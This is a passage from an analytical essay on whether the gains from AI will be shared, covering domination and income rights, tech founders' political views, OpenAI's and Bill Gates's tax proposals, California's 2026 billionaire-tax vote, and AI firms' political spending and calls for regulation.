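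Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on the probability of interference, so a power that nobody is likely to use limits it very little. Yet small probabilities add up over a lifetime. If there were a 1% chance each year that the owner would withdraw her support, the chance of her doing so within 50 years would be about 40%. She will also eventually die or sell the island, and the next owner may have other plans for the laboratory.

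### Whether rights would be enough

The most promising reply to Pettit's worry is that the law could remove the dependence. If every islander had a legal right to a share of what the machines produce, they would no longer depend on the owner's kindness. Most people already depend on farmers and power companies they have never met, and don't feel dominated, partly because they can go to another supplier or to court.

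Pettit would welcome such a law, since he thinks good laws create freedom. But somebody has to enforce it, and if the island's courts and police were also the owner's machines, the right would last only as long as she respected it. Judges would need to be independent of her, and the machines that carried out their rulings would have to obey the court. The islanders would also need some control over the law itself, because a legislature that answered only to her could quickly repeal their rights.

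Drago and Laine object that people who make the promise tend to skip this part. In *The Intelligence Curse* they describe a conversation with a well-connected person in AI, who agreed that machines would probably displace most workers but expected utopia by default: "We won't need jobs – we'll be free to self-actualize." They answer that nobody gets there "by having faith that someone else will figure it out". An anecdote about one unnamed person can't show how common the attitude is or that the promise is impossible to keep. But the criticism is fair to the argument as people usually make it. The third step is only that automation could give people an income, but the fourth depends on their actually getting it, and the argument leaves out who would have to provide it. Marx and Wilde did address that question, whatever was wrong with their solutions.

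Even with secure rights to income, the islanders would still have no influence over the island's future. Suppose the owner wants to clear the old town for a launch site. She offers everyone a better house on the other side of the island, pays for the move and breaks no law. The islanders keep everything their rights protect, but they may reasonably think they should have had a say in the decision. Drago and Laine express this as wanting people to be "not subjects, but players".

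One could object that a single vote among 10,000 is worth almost nothing, and that many people who can vote today don't. Some islanders would surely be glad to leave politics to others and go fishing. But the others would need political rights to share in decisions such as the move and to defend the income that lets their neighbours fish. They would also need the habit of using those rights. Marienthal is a discouraging example, because its people had votes and unlimited time and mostly gave up on politics.

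## What the makers and owners of AI promise, and what they pay for

People who own and build AI have said a lot about sharing its gains in surveys, interviews and policy papers. What they do when sharing becomes expensive would tell us more about whether they intend to do it. In 2026 some of them also spent very large sums on politics, so we can compare their statements with their spending.

### What rich people and founders told researchers

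Very rich people are hard to survey, and the best-known study of their political views is small. The political scientists Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright ran it as a pilot in the Chicago area in 2011. Interviewers spoke to 104 people between February and June, and the main analysis used 83 interviews. Respondents had $14 million on average, according to Demos' *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans*. Only 17% thought the government should redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich, compared with 52% of the general public. The gap was even wider on schools, with 35% of the wealthy and 87% of the public wanting the federal government to spend whatever it took to give every child a good public school. People worth $40 million or more seemed even more conservative, though a sample this small can't have included many of them.

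Technology founders gave quite different answers. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018), Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra approached 4,245 founders and chief executives from a database of technology companies, and 691 replied. Excluding non-U.S. citizens living abroad left about 600. Most were millionaires, and at least half led companies that had raised more than $1 million from investors. In the same week of February 2017, the researchers also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

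Of the founders, 83% supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and 82% supported universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes. But 82% also thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors. Each group also chose between four descriptions of what the government should do:

| The government should | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
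|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the wealthy for social programmes and regulate business tightly | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| Tax the wealthy for social programmes but not regulate tightly | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Regulate tightly but not tax the wealthy for social programmes | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| Do neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

The founders probably believe what they say about markets, and don't oppose regulation only because it would cost their companies money. To test this, the researchers asked half the founders whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. The founders were about as likely to defend the florists (96%) as Uber (93%), while most of the public thought the florists were being unfair. Stanford computer science students, who did not yet have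 companies to protect, also supported regulation less than other educated Democrats did. But founders who sincerely oppose regulation can still be as hard to restrain as those who are protecting their own interests.

The founders' combination of views matters for AI because a tax on the rich can give other people an income, while a union or a regulator gives them leverage. A founder with the majority view might have been willing to help pay the tram drivers to stay at home, but would not have wanted them to be able to stop the trams.

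These answers also cost the founders nothing, and the questions were about income taxes. Most of a successful founder's wealth is in shares, which produce little taxable income until the founder sells them. A founder can therefore sincerely support a high income tax without expecting to pay much of it.

The sector's politics looked different by the time AI became a major political issue. In 2017, 75% of the founders said they had supported Hillary Clinton for president and 9% Donald Trump. In 2024, Elon Musk spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz also endorsed Trump, and complained about the Biden administration's approach to cryptocurrency and AI and its proposal to tax gains on unsold assets. The heads of several large technology companies had prominent seats at Trump's inauguration in 2025.

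These are a few extremely rich men, and most founders in the survey ran much smaller companies, so it isn't clear that the typical founder has changed sides. Andreessen and Horowitz's complaints are also fairly consistent with the 2017 results. If founders supported Democrats despite the party's views on regulation, a Democratic government that regulated more was likely to lose some of them.

### Offers from OpenAI and Bill Gates

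The most detailed offer from an AI company follows the same pattern. It is a policy paper of about 13 pages that OpenAI published in April 2026. OpenAI's web page introducing it, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), promises ideas to "share prosperity" and argues that gradual policy changes won't be enough as AI approaches superintelligence. The paper's main proposal is a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in the growth AI produces, as Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains. AI companies would provide some of the initial money. The paper also suggests shifting taxes from wages towards company profits, capital gains and automated labour, according to *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week*.

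Parts of this would be expensive for OpenAI's shareholders, who would pay more tax on their gains. Other parts would help the company directly. OpenAI needs a lot of electricity, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) lists faster development of the electricity grid among the main recommendations. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, reads the paper largely as advertising from a company that faced stronger competition and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

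The paper's timing doesn't show whether OpenAI is sincere, because a company can believe in a proposal and also benefit from publishing it. The size of any contribution would be better evidence. If AI companies gave the fund shares worth $100 billion, that would be about $294 for each of 340 million Americans, and a 4% return would pay each person about $12 a year. To pay everyone $1,000 a year at the same return, the fund would need about $8.5 trillion. A contribution could therefore be very large for a company and still leave people dependent on their wages. The fund would also give citizens less direct control than owning shares themselves would.

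Bill Gates has gone further than OpenAI on taxing the rich. *Bill Gates believes a billionaire's tax is the only option* (Pringle, 2026) reports his view that AI will require changes in tax systems, including "the ability to tax billionaires". Gates does not think philanthropy can replace such a tax, because giving is voluntary. He is in a good position to judge, having promised nearly all his wealth, about $100 billion, to a foundation that must spend it within 20 years. Because of that promise, supporting the tax also costs him less than it would cost someone who intended to keep the money.

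Gates would tax robots and AI tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use. His reason is that an American employer who pays a worker $50,000 owes about $3,800 in payroll tax on top, but owes nothing similar on a $50,000 robot. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, has said he favours taxes in general but disagrees with Gates about this one. Huang has an interest in the matter because Nvidia sells the chips that produce the tokens, but economists without such an interest have also warned that taxing machines too early would discourage investment.

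Rich people often support the idea of a tax but object to the specific proposal. They may be right, since taxes can be badly designed. What they do about better versions shows whether they object to the design or to paying, and California provided an unusually good opportunity to see this.

### California's tax on billionaires

Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% of net worth, due in 2027, on billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026. Its sponsor, a healthcare workers' union, wanted to replace federal health funding that it expected the state to lose, and 90% of the revenue would have gone to healthcare.

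Californians rejected the billionaire tax in a vote on 3 November 2026. When the Associated Press called the result on 9 November, the count was 52.9% against and 47.1% in favour, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). These figures are not final, and the certified count must be published by 11 December, according to the California Secretary of State's *Election Results*.

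The main committee against the tax, Building a Better California, took in over $333 million, of which Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave more than $100 million. Opponents raised about ten times as much as supporters, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026).

Giving so much could make sense even for someone who cared only about money. A Californian with $100 billion would have owed $5 billion. A $100 million donation is 2% of that, so it would be worth making if it cut the chance of having to pay by more than two percentage points. Large fortunes also make it easier for a group to act together. When thousands of people each have a little at stake, each would rather leave the campaigning to the others, but one person with billions at stake may pay for it even if the others do nothing.

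The committee also backed two rival measures, Propositions 41 and 42. If either had passed with more votes than Proposition 40, courts could have blocked the tax even if a majority had voted for it. CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 41, which could have invalidated billionaire tax* explains that Proposition 41, which voters rejected, would have required the state auditor to review the programmes a new special tax would fund before that tax could go on the ballot.

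California's Proposition 42 passed with just over 51% of the vote after about 96% of ballots were counted, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes*. It amends the state constitution to ban new taxes on owning financial investments, retirement accounts, business interests and most other assets except real estate. It also bans most retroactive taxes. A wealth tax in California would now require voters to amend the constitution again.

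Proposition 42 is the best evidence of what its funders wanted. Many leading Democrats said they wanted the rich to pay more but disliked how Proposition 40 was written. Donors who agreed with them could have opposed Proposition 40 and paid for a campaign for a better tax. Instead, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026), billionaires put $159 million behind Proposition 42, which also rules out a differently written tax on assets. That sum probably overlaps with the $333 million, because the same committee ran both campaigns.

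Proposition 42's supporters included unions representing firefighters and police officers, which promoted it as a way to protect pensions and retirement savings. A ban on taxing only retirement accounts would have met that concern without protecting a billionaire's shares.

Brin and his Google co-founder Larry Page responded to the tax by starting to move out of California before the January deadline. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta promised in October to stay for eight years, unless something unforeseen happened. In return, Meta agreed to give him nonvoting shares, which he could sell to pay the tax while keeping control of the company. The arrangement would have passed part of the cost to Meta's other shareholders by slightly reducing the value of their shares. It also suggests that Zuckerberg valued his votes at least as much as his money. Founders may resist a wealth tax less than its size would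 suggest if it leaves them in control of their companies.

### Whether the tax would have cost more than it raised

Opponents argued that the tax would lose money in the long run, because billionaires who left to avoid it would stop paying California income tax. The union expected the tax to raise about $100 billion. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, estimated about $30 billion, partly because people with nearly 30% of the taxable wealth had already left. After subtracting lost income tax, the paper estimated that the state would end up $38.9 billion worse off.

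For the result to be so negative, the lost income tax must be worth about $69 billion today. *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, which describes an earlier version of the calculation, uses a standard formula for the present value of a yearly payment that continues for ever:

Present value = yearly payment ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is how much less a payment is worth for each year the state waits for it. If the people who left would have paid $2 billion a year, and the discount rate were three percentage points above the growth rate, the loss would be worth about $67 billion. If the difference were six points, the loss would be $33 billion and the tax would roughly break even. In the earlier version, the state lost money in 71% of simulations, and by $24.7 billion on average.

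The formula also assumes that the losses never end. If the people who left came back after five years, the state would lose only about $10 billion in income tax, and a levy that raised $30 billion would more than cover the loss. David Gamage, a law professor who helped to write Proposition 40, made this objection to the Hoover paper. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Will California’s Billionaire Tax Pay Off?*, he argued that a one-time tax gives people little reason to stay away permanently. He also pointed out that recent taxes on high incomes in Massachusetts and on capital gains in Washington had raised more than expected. Those taxes were much smaller relative to a billionaire's fortune, so they are only a rough guide. Billionaires might also not have believed supporters who said the tax would be levied only once.

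The state's Legislative Analyst's Office was less pessimistic than the Hoover researchers. In *Proposition 40*, it expected the tax to raise tens of billions of dollars over several years and to reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year, if at all. On those figures, the state would probably have gained, though much of the gain could have disappeared over time.

The estimates also include people who had already left before Californians voted. Rejecting the tax could not recover their income tax unless they returned. Voters in November therefore had to consider how many more people would leave if the tax passed and how many would return if it failed. Anyone who moved after 1 January would still have owed the tax, unless a court rejected that date. The California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire Tax Explained* describes a legal challenge as likely.

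Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax because he thought it would drive away the richest residents, whose income tax the state budget relies on heavily. He supports a national minimum tax on people worth over $100 million. His position is coherent, since moving from California to Nevada is much easier than escaping a federal tax. It is also convenient for a possible presidential candidate, because he could support taxing the rich without immediately offending rich Californians. But besides opposing Proposition 40, he endorsed Proposition 42. If he were worried only about billionaires moving to other states, he could have left California free to join a later tax agreement with those states.

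### Whether the money decided the vote

The figures don't prove that spending of $333 million decided the result, though the tax's supporters accused billionaires of buying the election. In October a poll by the University of California, Berkeley found 45% of registered voters in favour of the tax, 43% against and 12% undecided. About 47% of the final vote was in favour, so most of the late movement was probably undecided people voting no. Advertising could have persuaded them, but undecided voters often reject a complicated proposal when they are unsure what it would do, whoever pays for the advertisements.

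The opposition also had advantages that didn't depend on Brin. Newsom opposed the tax, as did Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association, which normally side with Democrats. When an earlier tax on top incomes, which would have paid for electric cars, was defeated, an expert interviewed by CalMatters (2022) named the governor's opposition as one of the main reasons. The ride-hailing company Lyft had spent heavily in favour of that tax. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, sees the latest result as part of a long history of Californians voting against higher taxes.

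Yet the same voters approved Proposition 3, which makes permanent an existing tax on high incomes that pays for schools (LAist, *Schools to get billions in funding with passage of Prop 3*, 2026). *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (Hwang, Yu and Kuang, 2026) concludes that voters were more willing to tax income than personal assets. That preference benefits billionaires. A paper co-written by one of Proposition 40's drafters estimated that they pay about 0.2% of their wealth each year in state income tax, so the proposed 5% levy on wealth would have equalled about 25 years of those payments.

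The votes on the rival measures are more evidence that money had limited influence, since the same committee backed both and voters rejected one and only narrowly passed the other. Voters also split sharply by age on the tax on billionaires, although everyone could see the same campaign. Most of those under 30 supported the tax, while about seven in ten of those aged 65 or over opposed it.

The spending may still have mattered. If it changed the minds of only 3% of voters, it decided the result, because the tax would have been narrowly ahead had those voters switched from no to yes. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar places that saw different amounts of advertising for reasons unrelated to how they were likely to vote. Comparing spending with results alone would mislead them, because donors spend most when they are afraid of losing.

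### Money for candidates

AI companies and investors also gave money to committees that support political candidates. The largest of the new committees, Leading the Future, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The committee wants a single national policy on AI in place of separate state laws, and opposes candidates it thinks would regulate the industry too heavily. On the other side, in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

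Brockman gave his own money, so his donations don't commit OpenAI to anything, but they contrast with its policy paper. An executive can want the state to share out the gains from AI and to interfere less with the companies that produce them, as most of the founders did in 2017. But if Leading the Future's candidates share only the second aim, the donations make the fund less likely, because a legislature reluctant to regulate AI companies may also be reluctant to tax them.

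Anthropic's donation is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, since it cost money and could lead to rules that bind Anthropic. It isn't conclusive, because some rules would hurt Anthropic's competitors more than they hurt Anthropic. It would help to know which rules the company's lobbyists try to strengthen once a bill exists, and which they try to weaken.

A political committee's record of wins and losses is a poor measure of its influence. It can improve its record by supporting candidates in safe seats, and other candidates it supports may win for unrelated reasons. The cryptocurrency industry's committee, Fairshake, spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Brown lost narrowly in a state that Trump won easily, so nobody can be sure that the money beat him. Other senators still had reason to wonder whether criticising cryptocurrency was worth the risk,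 and a committee that frightens enough legislators can change the law without spending anything on their races.

### Asking the government for limits

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess the risks of their models, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training. A company that built a much stronger model would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

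David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that firms shape the rules meant to restrain them, to their own advantage. It usually works through fixed costs. If every developer had to spend $50 million a year on testing, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. The rules would protect the large company from a future rival even if the testing were useful.

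Whether Amodei's plan would do this depends on who has to follow it. Rules that apply only to the most advanced models would spare most start-ups, at least until they came close to the leaders. The waiting period could even hurt the leader. Suppose one company is 120 days ahead of its nearest rival. If only the company with the strongest model has to wait, a 75-day delay cuts its lead to 45 days. If each company has to wait when it reaches the same level, the lead stays at 120 days. A company that wanted to protect its position would prefer the second version, while one that mainly wanted time for safety checks should be willing to accept either.

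The public-spirited explanation is that developers, like the five in the earlier example, all race although each would be better off if none did. It then makes sense for a developer to keep racing while asking the government to restrain everyone. Doing both is therefore not proof of hypocrisy, but a developer whose call for limits was only for show would do the same.

Both motives can produce the same law. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported for moral reasons and bootleggers supported because the bans removed their legal competitors. Legislators can keep the testing and remove the parts that protect incumbents without deciding which motive Amodei has. For example, they can fund small companies' tests with a levy on large ones. Amodei's reaction to such a change would be better evidence of his motives than his essays are.

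Some of the evidence could come from the companies' own conduct. A developer worried about its strongest model could let outside evaluators into its laboratory without waiting for a law, because this would not slow it down much. It would also be evidence if a company kept supporting the waiting period after taking the lead, or dropped it after falling behind.

### Agreements between rivals

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

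The subscribers' worry is common in antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from agreeing not to compete. If four AI companies agreed to train new models half as often, they could save billions of dollars on computing without losing customers, who would pay the same for older models. But if the next model were dangerous, the agreement would protect those customers and everyone else.

Public statements of support do not by themselves prove an agreement. Each leader might have decided independently that slowing down was wise or good publicity. American law also generally allows competitors to lobby the government together, even for rules that would help them. Messages between the companies would be much better evidence. Messages about saving money or keeping prices up would support the subscribers' account, while messages about test results and how to check that nobody was cheating would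 support the safety explanation.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The risk of abuse would depend on what the exemption allowed. Companies would find it hard to fix prices if they could only share information about dangerous behaviour in their models, with officials present, but an exemption that let them agree privately on when to release new models would be easier to abuse. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

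### The White House accord

While Congress considered laws and the courts considered the lawsuit, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. Its commitments are voluntary. In December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

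The companies may have signed because they wanted common safety standards sooner than Congress could provide them. A voluntary accord is quick to reach, and officials can easily revise it when the technology changes. The companies may also have hoped the accord would make a binding law look unnecessary, as industries often have with voluntary codes. The president gains from the accord either way, because companies that depend on his goodwill are easier to influence than companies that only have to obey a statute. A later president could use that influence for something other than safety.

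How the auditors work will be more informative than how many companies hire one. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor, and decides what the public may read, can satisfy the accord with little risk of embarrassment. An auditor would be a real constraint if it could publish critical findings without the company's permission, or examine a model before its release. The companies could also show that they meant their promises by supporting a law that made the same commitments compulsory, with penalties for breaking them. Such a law would demand little more of a signatory that was already keeping its promises.
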